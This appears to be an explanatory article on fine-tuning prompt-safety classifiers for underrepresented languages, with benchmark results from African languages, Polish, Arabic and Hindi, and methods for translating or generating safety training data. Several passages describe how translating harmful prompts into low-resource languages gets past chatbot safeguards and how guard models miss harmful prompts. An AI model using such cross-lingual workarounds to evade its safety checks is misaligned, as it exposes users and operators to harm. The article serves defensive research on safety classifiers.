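# Fine-tuning prompt-safety classifiers for underrepresented languages, and how far the gains transfer to other languages

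## What is a prompt-safety classifier, and when is a language underrepresented?

A prompt-safety classifier is a model that labels a user's message to an AI system as safe or harmful before the system answers it. Companies that run chatbots can block a message labeled harmful, return a fixed reply or, for a message about suicide, show a helpline number. Developers trained most existing classifiers mainly on English, and these classifiers do worse in languages with little training text. The usual remedy is to train an existing classifier further on examples in the language it handles badly, many of them written or translated by other models.

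### Where the classifier sits

Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests. Because the same model refuses and answers, an operator who wants a stricter policy has to retrain the chatbot or give it new instructions, and a user who finds a wording that gets past the refusal gets the answer. A prompt-safety classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt whether or not the chatbot would have refused it. The operator can replace the classifier or make it stricter without changing the chatbot.

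A response classifier checks the chatbot's answer instead of the user's request. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023), which introduced Meta's classifier of that name, treats the two checks as different tasks because users mostly ask for things and AI systems mostly supply them. In its example, a user asks the harmless question of how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant encourages a crime by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. The opposite case, a harmful request that the assistant politely refuses, is just as common in practice, so *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain et al., 2025) gives every exchange in its training data separate labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful response and a refusal.

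The response checker in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, can have the model rewrite an offending passage, or cut off an answer at the first sentence that breaks a rule. A prompt classifier has less information because it must label a request before the model responds.

### Encoder classifiers and guard models

Developers build prompt-safety classifiers in two main forms. An encoder classifier turns the text into a list of numbers (a vector) and computes a harm score from it. The smaller of the two Polish classifiers that Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe is a typical case. It starts from an existing Polish encoder with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which turns any message into a vector *h* of 768 numbers. For each of five kinds of harm (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm) the classifier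 then computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the software flags any message that scores above it.

A guard model is a generative language model fine-tuned to write a verdict. Llama Guard's input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required reply format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", adds a second line with the category code. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word-piece, the probability of "unsafe" as the first piece of the reply can serve as the harm score.

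*PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classification in Polish, used both forms. Two guard models received each text inside a template that lists the risk categories, while a Polish encoder, HerBERT, received only the text. The template gives some flexibility, because an operator can edit the list of categories without retraining the model. But the guard models have eight billion parameters, about sixty times as many as HerBERT.

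### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

In this invented example, a classifier receives 100 prompts, of which human annotators judged 20 harmful and 80 safe. Each row shows the same classifier with a different threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged (of 20) | Safe prompts flagged (of 80) | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 83% | 50% | 2.5% | 62.5 |
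| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 10% | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 24 | 44% | 95% | 30% | 60.3 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe prompts that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here 16 of 24. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), on a scale of 0 to 100. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful prompts but also more safe ones. No threshold in the table gives both high recall and few false alarms, which would require a classifier that better separates harmful prompts from safe ones.

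Wróbel and colleagues ran into this trade-off with a real product. The first version of their small classifier flagged too many messages about crime, so they recalibrated its threshold for that category. The false-alarm rate on ordinary user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but recall on a separate set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. With the recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10% in the middle row of the table, a classifier given 1,000 prompts, of which only 10 are harmful, flags 8 harmful prompts and 99 safe ones. Precision drops to about 7% and F1 drops from 72.7 to about 14, although recall and the false-alarm rate are unchanged. An F1 from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on real traffic, where harmful prompts are usually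 a small minority.

Even on a fixed test set, the choice of threshold can change F1 more than the choice of model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a third label, "controversial", for prompts on which policies differ. These prompts count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The largest model's F1 on ToxicChat, an English test, is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another English test, it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 over seven English tests uses the better mode for each test. If either mode is used for all seven, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that the report gives for PolyGuard. The lower figure is more realistic because an operator has to choose one mode in advance.

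Adjusting the threshold is a poor way to fix a classifier that handles a language badly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that raising sensitivity without data that separates harm from ordinary speech silences more of the language's speakers, while lowering it leaves them less protected. The classifier needs training to distinguish the two more accurately.

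### How researchers rank languages by data

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known ranking of languages by available data. It sorts them into six classes based on how many labelled datasets each language has in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it has, as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

Class 0 contains 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, which have almost no text, labelled or unlabelled. Class 1 languages have some text but hardly any labels. The 19 languages in class 2, including Zulu, Lao and Maltese, have a few small labelled datasets. Class 3 languages, such as Indonesian and Ukrainian, have plenty of text on the web, but labelled data is scarcer. Class 4 includes Russian and Korean. Only seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, are in class 5.

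These counts are now old. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classes predate large language models and that the amount of web text has changed a great deal since. Many recent papers instead measure a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for training language models. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, low-resource between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low-resource below that. The table gives shares from a crawl in early 2026, as listed in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages.

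| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

Speaker numbers predict little here. Icelandic has nearly four times the share of Tagalog with less than a two-hundredth of the speakers.

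The 0.1% line is convenient but rough. Common Crawl's language detector recognises 160 of the world's 7,000 or so languages, so most have no measured share, and *M-GATE* warns that the shares for languages in non-Latin scripts are probably too low. Papers also disagree about particular languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) puts Bengali in the middle band by its Common Crawl share but also lists it among the low-resource languages of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in nine languages.

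### Languages with plenty of text and little safety data

Polish and Arabic, which both feature heavily in research on safety classifiers, are not short of text by any of these measures. *MLAIRE* (2026), which sorts languages mainly by the Joshi classes, counts both as high-resource. But they lack safety data, meaning prompts labelled as harmful or safe, preferably written by speakers of the language.

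Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, propose calling Persian "annotation-scarce" instead of low-resource. Persian makes up about 0.7% of Common Crawl pages, and one Persian collection holds 72.9 billion tokens (word-pieces), but labels for many specialised tasks are scarce, narrow or hard to obtain. Collecting more web text would not supply the missing labels.

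Polish and Arabic are also underrepresented in safety data. Wróbel and colleagues found so few safety tools for Polish that they recruited over 1,500 volunteers to label 6,885 texts. The best-known earlier Polish classifier was trained partly on translated English data. *Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic safety test for which native speakers translated the general questions from Chinese into English and then into Arabic, and 22 native speakers wrote new questions on regional topics. The harmful training prompts in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) are translations into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which few people use when they chat. A language can thus be underrepresented because it has little text of any kind, like Kinyarwanda, or little labelled safety data, like Polish.

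### Why a model trained on English safety data can work in another language

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model on examples of a specific task. The training program gives the model a labelled prompt, measures how far the model's output is from the label, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Some methods, such as LoRA, leave the original weights fixed and train small added matrices. Because the model has already learned the language, the labelled set can be small. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on about three quarters of some 14,000 annotated prompts and responses, in roughly one pass through the data. Earlier safety training also helps with a new safety task. Llama Guard needed only a fifth as many training examples as the underlying Llama 2 model to reach the same performance on ToxicChat.

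Multilingual pretraining explains how the skill might transfer between languages. Before fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict missing or following words in huge quantities of unlabelled text in many languages. The same weights serve every language, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors even in different languages. If a request for bomb-making instructions in Swahili gets nearly the same vector as its English translation, a boundary learned from English labels will put both on the harmful side. According to Joshi and colleagues, such models need unlabelled text in every language but labels in only some.

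How closely the vectors match varies widely between languages. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a multilingual encoder matched English sentences with their translations by how close their vectors were. It failed in 7.8% of cases for Arabic and in 60.7% for Amharic, a related Semitic language with far less text. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to grammatical features of Amharic that are rare among well-resourced languages, though the shortage of text could explain it too. The kind of text also matters. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report on automated analysis of non-English content, the clean text in low-resource languages comes largely from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. Requests for drugs or weapons are rarely written in these styles.

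Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into subword pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which its developers derived from the most frequent character sequences in their training text. Common English words usually stay whole. A word in an underrepresented language may break into many fragments that carry little meaning alone, and if a script is missing from the vocabulary, some tokenisers fall back on raw bytes, using three for each Khmer character. The model then has to work out the meaning from pieces it rarely saw in pretraining. Zamir and colleagues note that longer sequences of pieces also increase cost and delay for the user.

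### From English to 119 languages

Llama Guard, an early guard model that Meta released in December 2023, was fine-tuned only on English data. Most of the underlying model's pretraining data was also English, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

By 2025, reported coverage had grown to 17 languages with PolyGuard, including Polish and Arabic, and to 119 languages and dialects with Qwen3Guard. Much of the training data came from machine translation. Of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are translations of an English dataset. Qwen3Guard was trained on over 1.19 million examples, nearly half of them in Chinese or English, and thirteen languages account for 94% of the total. For most of the 119, Qwen3Guard must therefore depend on what its base model learned in pretraining, with very little safety training in the language.

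## How well do existing classifiers work in underrepresented languages?

Most released guard models do much worse in African languages than in English, and several do little better than guessing. General-purpose language models usually outperform them. Most of the evidence comes from evaluations published in 2026.

### Sorting safe prompts from harmful ones

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to how prompt-safety classifiers are used in practice. The test set has about 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Grok 3, a language model from xAI, wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, then two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. For a scenario in which fraudsters pose as aid agencies in Goma, in eastern Congo, a harmless prompt asks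 how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Three native speakers labelled every prompt. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions, and native speakers corrected them. Every prompt also exists in English, so a model's scores on the same content can be compared in both languages.

They report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts, weighted by the number of each. Safe and harmful prompts are about equally common here, so random guessing would score about 50, and labeling every prompt safe would score 33.

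The guard models came from five families: Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard, DynaGuard and PolyGuard. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1 or less in the African languages, which is close to chance. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma averaged 53.1, higher than the 27-billion version. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones.

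General models did better on the same question. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a Qwen model with extra training on African-language text, averaged 90.6, the best result among open models. The strongest commercial and open models kept much of their English performance in African languages, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about 15 points. A classifier can also perform poorly despite a small gap between languages. The 4-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen3.5 scored slightly higher in African languages than in English, but its English score was only 41.8.

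Scores on real traffic would probably be lower, because real messages are often less clear-cut than the test prompts. Azime and colleagues asked Grok for prompts that were either benign or "highly dangerous or illegal", and the annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels. The researchers also drew every model's instructions from the same set of five (paid models got only one, to save money), whereas developers train guard models on their own input format. An unfamiliar format could lower a guard model's score in any language, so the difference between English and African-language scores is better evidence of a language problem than the African-language score alone.

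### Naming the kind of harm

Azime and colleagues also tested how well models choose one of ten harm categories, such as privacy and data misuse or political manipulation, in African languages. The dedicated guard models had average F1 scores of 0.33 or less (33 on the 0 to 100 scale), many of them below 0.10. This task is different from separating safe prompts from harmful ones, so the scores do not mean that guard models catch only a third of harmful prompts.

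The category task is hard for every model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, the best commercial models in the African languages, averaged 0.54. Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, a general model adapted to African languages, scored 58 in English and 55 in the African languages, so language accounts for little of the task's difficulty. No model scored above 0.17 on "ethical and moral risk", a category the researchers took from work on African AI policy and that English safety tests seldom include. A prompt can also fit several categories, and the annotators had to pick the most obvious one. A wrong category matters more to an operator that answers messages about suicide with a helpline number than to one that blocks every harmful message.

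A guard model could also get a low score by writing something that matches none of the ten labels, and Azime and colleagues do not state how they scored such answers. For multiple-choice scoring, they took the option the model gave the highest probability, which always yields a valid label. For written answers, they restricted the safe-or-harmful task to two words but describe no rule for unreadable output. Some of the lowest category scores may therefore reflect a failure to follow the requested format.

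### Applying local rules to a conversation

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model, given a short written policy and a conversation in an African language, can tell if the AI assistant's replies obey the policy. It tests response checking rather than prompt checking, but it covers several of the same guard models and compares their performance in English and African languages.

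The test items are based on questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. One question is about the belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them. GPT-5 used each question and its context to write five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages. After they removed poor translations, 2,307 test items in ten languages remained.

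They tested eight guard models and seven general ones. Five of the guard models apply fixed harm categories: Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's NeMoGuard, and the multilingual PolyGuard, CultureGuard and Qwen3Guard. The other three, DynaGuard and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply rules that the operator supplies. The table gives F1 in three conditions, and the averages are simple means of the rows.

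| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Rules and conversation in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard models, fixed categories** | | | |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
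| **Guard models, operator's rules** | | | |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| **Average of guard models** | 71.3 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| **General models** | | | |
| Qwen 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
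| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| **Average of general models** | 97.5 | 79.9 | 73.1 |

Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that cross-lingual transfer gives "partial but insufficient coverage". None of the 15 models had trained on pairs of rules and conversations in African languages, so their scores in the last two columns reflect skills learned in other languages. With English rules, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 87.6 on African-language conversations. But every model except PolyGuard scored lower, by 6 to 35 points, when the conversations were in an African language instead of English. Eleven of the 15 scored lower still when the rules were also in the African language, so an operator using one of those models would get better results by keeping the rules in English.

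PolyGuard's scores are steady but low. Each question yielded one compliant and one violating conversation, so if the final test set kept that balance, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 67. PolyGuard scores below that in all three conditions. The test also disadvantages models with fixed categories, because a reply can break a local rule without fitting any of their categories.

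The general models started from a much higher score than the guard models but lost slightly more between the first and last columns, about 24 points on average compared with 20. They kept less of their English performance here than the strongest general models did in AfriGuard. One likely reason is that the task requires a model to check several turns of conversation against several rules.

Abdullahi and colleagues argue that large-scale safety training can make a model fit English patterns too closely. Their evidence is that gpt-oss-safeguard 120B scored 52.0 in the last column, while the general model it came from scored 64.6. This is weak support, because the safeguard version was slightly ahead on the same African-language conversations when the rules were in English. At 20 billion parameters, the safeguard version was ahead in both African-language conditions, and it beat every general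 model except DeepSeek in the last column.

Performance also varied between the African languages. When all the text was in the African language, the models misclassified 24% of items in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The ranking of Luganda and Nyanja is uncertain because the test had only 74 and 39 items in those languages, compared with 435 in Swahili. Translation may also have caused some of the errors. Before filtering, the translated rules scored far lower for quality than the conversations in several languages, and native speakers checked only 20 items in each of four languages.

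### Two guard families in languages they claim to support

A guard model can do badly even in a language on its supported list. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard on public hate-speech tests in eleven languages, all of which were in PolyGuard's training data. Native speakers wrote or checked the test statements. For each language, the researchers used about 140 hateful statements without slurs or open insults, and at least 418 harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

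The table below includes AUC, the probability that a model gives a random hateful statement a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the threshold. The last column shows the average of individual native speakers' accuracy on the hateful statements and their accuracy on the harmless ones, for the same set of statements.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: AUC | Native speakers |
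|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In Arabic and romanised Hindi, both models are close to chance on statements that native speakers separate well. Moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 across the other nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and left romanised Hindi at 0.54. Latin letters may explain part of the Hindi result, but not the Arabic one.

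Both models flagged fewer harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed a lot of hate in it. Reporting only false alarms would therefore wrongly suggest that the models work well for Hindi speakers.

Sampling error alone does not explain the differences in missed hate between languages. Even a classifier that served all eleven languages equally would show some gap between the best and worst in a finite test. Sabadin and colleagues estimated that chance would produce a gap of about 24 points for Qwen3Guard 8B, but the actual gap was 69 points. For false alarms, however, the gaps for both larger models were no bigger than chance would produce.

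Developers built these models to judge requests to an AI system under a broad policy, not hate speech between people, so the false-alarm rates may be higher than an operator would see. None of the eleven languages is short of text, so the shortfall could be larger in a language with less text, such as Twi. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells moderation based on behaviour, the approach their paper favours, but they tested none of its products and released their code and the result for every statement.

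### Separating the causes

Researchers have studied the same problem in chatbots for longer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. But a raw failure rate is not enough to tell whether the cause is a weak model, a hard language, hard prompts or a problem with particular prompts in that language.

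Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* using item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. They tested AI systems' own replies, not classifiers. They analyzed 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models to 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten attempts at each prompt. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe.

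The model for the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is the function that encoder classifiers also use to compute a score. The terms are:

- θ, the general safety of the AI system, and δ, an adjustment for that system in that language;
- β, the hardness of the prompt in English;
- γ, the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts;
- τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language;
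- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α = 1 and θ − β = 3. The system then gives a safe reply in English 95% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, the rate falls to 92%. If one prompt in that language also has τ = 2, the rate falls to 62% for that prompt alone.

The researchers can estimate these terms separately because every system received every prompt in every language. If all systems do worse on nearly all prompts in Swahili, the effect is counted in γ. If they all do worse on only one Swahili prompt, it is counted in τ, and if only one system does worse in Swahili, it is counted in δ. Separating γ from τ also requires assuming that most values of τ are close to zero. Otherwise, the model could fit the same data with either a harder language or many harder prompts.

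In these results, safety did not consistently fall with the amount of text in a language. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones. Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of attempts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that any failure to understand the Bengali and other low-resource prompts explained very little of the difference. The pattern seems to depend on the model family. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found the familiar pattern of lower safety outside English in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, which gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful prompts in English but 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

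Gaps tied to particular prompts were most common in the languages with the least text. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were overrepresented among the largest gaps.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but it caused some of the largest. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" was translated as "warm a car". Other large gaps occurred in prompts with perfect translations, where native speakers sometimes pointed to a cultural mismatch.

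Nobody has applied this method to the guard models in the AfriGuard or UbuntuGuard tests, so it is less certain why they fall short. If a classifier handles a language poorly in general, fine-tuning on a few labelled prompts probably won't be enough, and it may need more pretraining text or a different base model. If it fails only on certain kinds of request, a small set of examples of those requests might close much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the prompts with the largest gaps, but have not tried it.

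## How is training data made for a language that has almost none?

A base model that already reads a language needs only a modest set of labelled prompts to learn the safety task, but many languages lack even a set that size. Recruiting native speakers to write harmful requests is slow and expensive, so researchers use models to translate, rewrite or invent the prompts. These methods get their labels from different sources, so the labels can become wrong in different ways.

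| Method | Source of the prompt | Source of the label | How the label can become wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | An English safety dataset | The English original | The translation softens, garbles or loses the request |
| Cultural adaptation | An English prompt, rewritten with local people, places and customs | The English original, often with a recheck by other models | The rewriting changes how harmful the request is |
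| Direct generation | A model writing in the target language | Models that judge the finished prompt | The judging model misreads the language or the local norm |
| Template filling | An English prompt with new words in place of the harmful ones | The English original | The new word makes the request milder or more severe |

### Translating English safety data

The simplest method is to machine-translate an English dataset and keep its labels. SEALGuard, a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, is an example. Lemofouet and colleagues describe its data as 266,000 prompts in nine languages, some translated and some local, and report a defence success rate 48% higher than Llama Guard's. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same data simply as Google-translated. The prompts come from a collection that is also used as a benchmark, so part of the 48% may come from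 similar phrasing in the training and test prompts.

Keeping the original prompt's label assumes that the translation asks for the same thing. In the previous section's example, "hot-wire a car" was mistranslated as "warm a car". That prompt would enter the training set labelled as harmful, and a classifier trained on it would become more likely to flag harmless messages.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI on its prompt-safety classifier, documents several other failures. The developers used large language models to translate English prompts into 46 languages. One model refused to translate a harmful prompt and wrote its refusal in Swahili. Their filter looked only for English refusal phrases, so the refusal went into the data as a harmless prompt. They now turn each translation into a vector and drop it if the vector is too close to that of any of 16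 stock refusals. In Yoruba, over 27% of one provider's output was text that repeated in a loop.

A second model also checks whether each harmful translation keeps the intent of the English, and rejects those that soften it. In a trial with Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba because no available model could judge translations into them reliably, so the languages most at risk of bad translations get the fewest checks.

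For *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to translate English prompts and then label the safety of each translation. They discarded any translation whose label conflicted with that of the original prompt. Because the same model did both jobs, if it misinterpreted a word, the same error could affect both the translation and the check.

Even a correctly labelled translation may not read like anything a native speaker would type. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) found that translated prompts are phrased unnaturally and keep English assumptions. In their example, they change a German translation of a request about Thanksgiving dinner to use the German name for the harvest festival, and then make it about Christmas, which matters more in Germany. They rewrote prompts this way in 12 European languages, including German, Basque and Welsh, and fine-tuned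 a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Its accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test was 57.9%, compared with 52.5% for the same model fine-tuned on plain translations. The prompts were general instructions, not safety data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to safety classifiers.

Lemofouet and colleagues report that naively translated training data lowered the performance of LionGuard 2, a safety classifier for Singapore's mix of languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* offers one explanation. Translation models tend to turn terse or slangy requests into polished prose, and the classifier may then use that polish to predict the label. HaloGuard's developers therefore instruct the translator to name each prompt's register before translating it, and to preserve that register.

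### CultureGuard: adapting the data before translating it

The pipeline behind CultureGuard, one of the guard models in the UbuntuGuard test, addresses the English assumptions first. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA (not the Joshi team that ranked languages by data) converted an English safety dataset into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. All eight languages have plenty of text, but the steps would work for any language that a translation system handles well.

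The pipeline starts with cultural data segregation, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model separates English examples that depend on a particular culture from those that do not. For example, a question about how to rob a house is generic, but a request for another joke about Jews counts as cultural because it may have little relevance in a place like India. The model's sorting matched GPT-4o's on 95.3% of the test data, though this does not show that the sorting was correct.

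In cultural data adaptation, another model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrites the cultural examples, changing names, places, foods, festivals and idioms while trying to keep the intent. For India, the adapted request is for another joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. The model rewrites in English, since open models handle English best. Four models, two of them guard models, then label the new text, and the pipeline keeps it only if their majority label matches the original.

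Machine translation comes next. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate after comparing several systems, partly because it does not refuse harmful text.

The last stage, quality filtering, has two checks. First, the software translates each item back into English, and an English guard model labels both the original and the back-translation. If the labels differ, the software discards the item. This check would probably catch the car example, because the back-translation would mention warming a car and the guard model would label it safe. It also removes good items when a faulty back-translation changes the label. Second, a language model scores each translation for fluency, accuracy and similar qualities, and the software discards those below 3.5 out of 5. Joshi and colleagues deliberately set this threshold low because they consider a changed label more damaging than a slightly changed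 meaning.

The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English. Part of it comes from 10,000 synthetic jailbreak exchanges (attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules), which the team also translated. Lemofouet and colleagues write that native speakers validated the data, but Joshi and colleagues mention only manually checking a small subset and describe the method as needing no human input.

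Requiring an adapted example to keep its original label can exclude or mislabel harms that exist only in the target culture. Suppose an English prompt is harmless, but its local counterpart is a slur against a minority. The pipeline discards the example if the four models recognise the slur, and otherwise adds it to the data labelled "safe". Joshi and colleagues accept that a fixed list of harm categories may miss such cases. They also found that Mixtral sometimes returned a text unchanged or altered only surface details.

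Adaptation improved the classifier slightly. Across eight sets of prompts and responses, the average F1 was 81.69 with translation alone and 82.78 with adaptation. On prompts from the culture-specific part of the team's own test set, F1 rose from 92.97 to 94.84. The largest gain, 4.0 points, came on PolyGuard's prompt test. But F1 on that test also rose 3.7 points in English, although the team adapted the data only for the other eight languages. More varied training data, or chance differences between training runs, could therefore explain part of the improvement. Adding the jailbreak examples and the quality filter brought the average to 84.17.

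### How label errors add up

Translation and adaptation can each spoil some labels, and the errors accumulate. In this invented example, 1,000 English prompts start with correct labels. Translation preserves 95% of them and adaptation preserves 90%, so the share still correct is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

That leaves 855 correct labels and 145 wrong ones. A filter then removes 80% of the mislabeled prompts and 5% of the correctly labeled ones. About 812 correct and 29 wrong labels remain, so about 3.4% (29 / 841) are wrong. The filter discards about 159 prompts, 43 of which had correct labels.

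The calculation assumes that translation errors and adaptation errors are independent, and that the filter catches every kind of error equally well. The second assumption is doubtful. Suppose 45 of the 145 wrong labels concern local harms that the filter's guard model does not detect. The filter removes 80% of the other 100 errors but none of these 45, so 65 wrong labels remain among about 877 items, or 7.4%. Most of the remaining errors would be in the culture-specific examples that the adaptation was meant to supply.

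The kind of labelling error also matters more than the number of errors. Correct examples usually outweigh wrong labels scattered at random, but if the same slur is always labelled safe, the classifier learns to let it through. A test set made by the same pipeline would contain the same mistake, so it would not reveal the problem.

Strict filtering can be worth the lost data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment on training assistants, not classifiers, in which 40,000 filtered examples matched or outperformed 200,000 unfiltered ones.

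### Writing prompts directly in the target language

Tasawong and colleagues created the training data for their SEA-Guard classifiers without an English seed. All the prompts concern Southeast Asian culture. The classifiers cover Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese and English.

The software first picks a cultural topic, a country, a type of prompt and an intended label, giving priority to combinations with few examples so far. One agent (a language model with a set role) writes guidelines for that combination, much like instructions for human annotators. A second agent, Gemma-SEA-LION, which was developed for Southeast Asia, then writes the prompt in the chosen language from the viewpoint of someone of a given country, age and sex. The country matters because neighbours can observe the same custom differently. At the Songkran new year festival, Buddhist bathing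 comes at the start in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so a prompt that suits one country may be inappropriate in the other.

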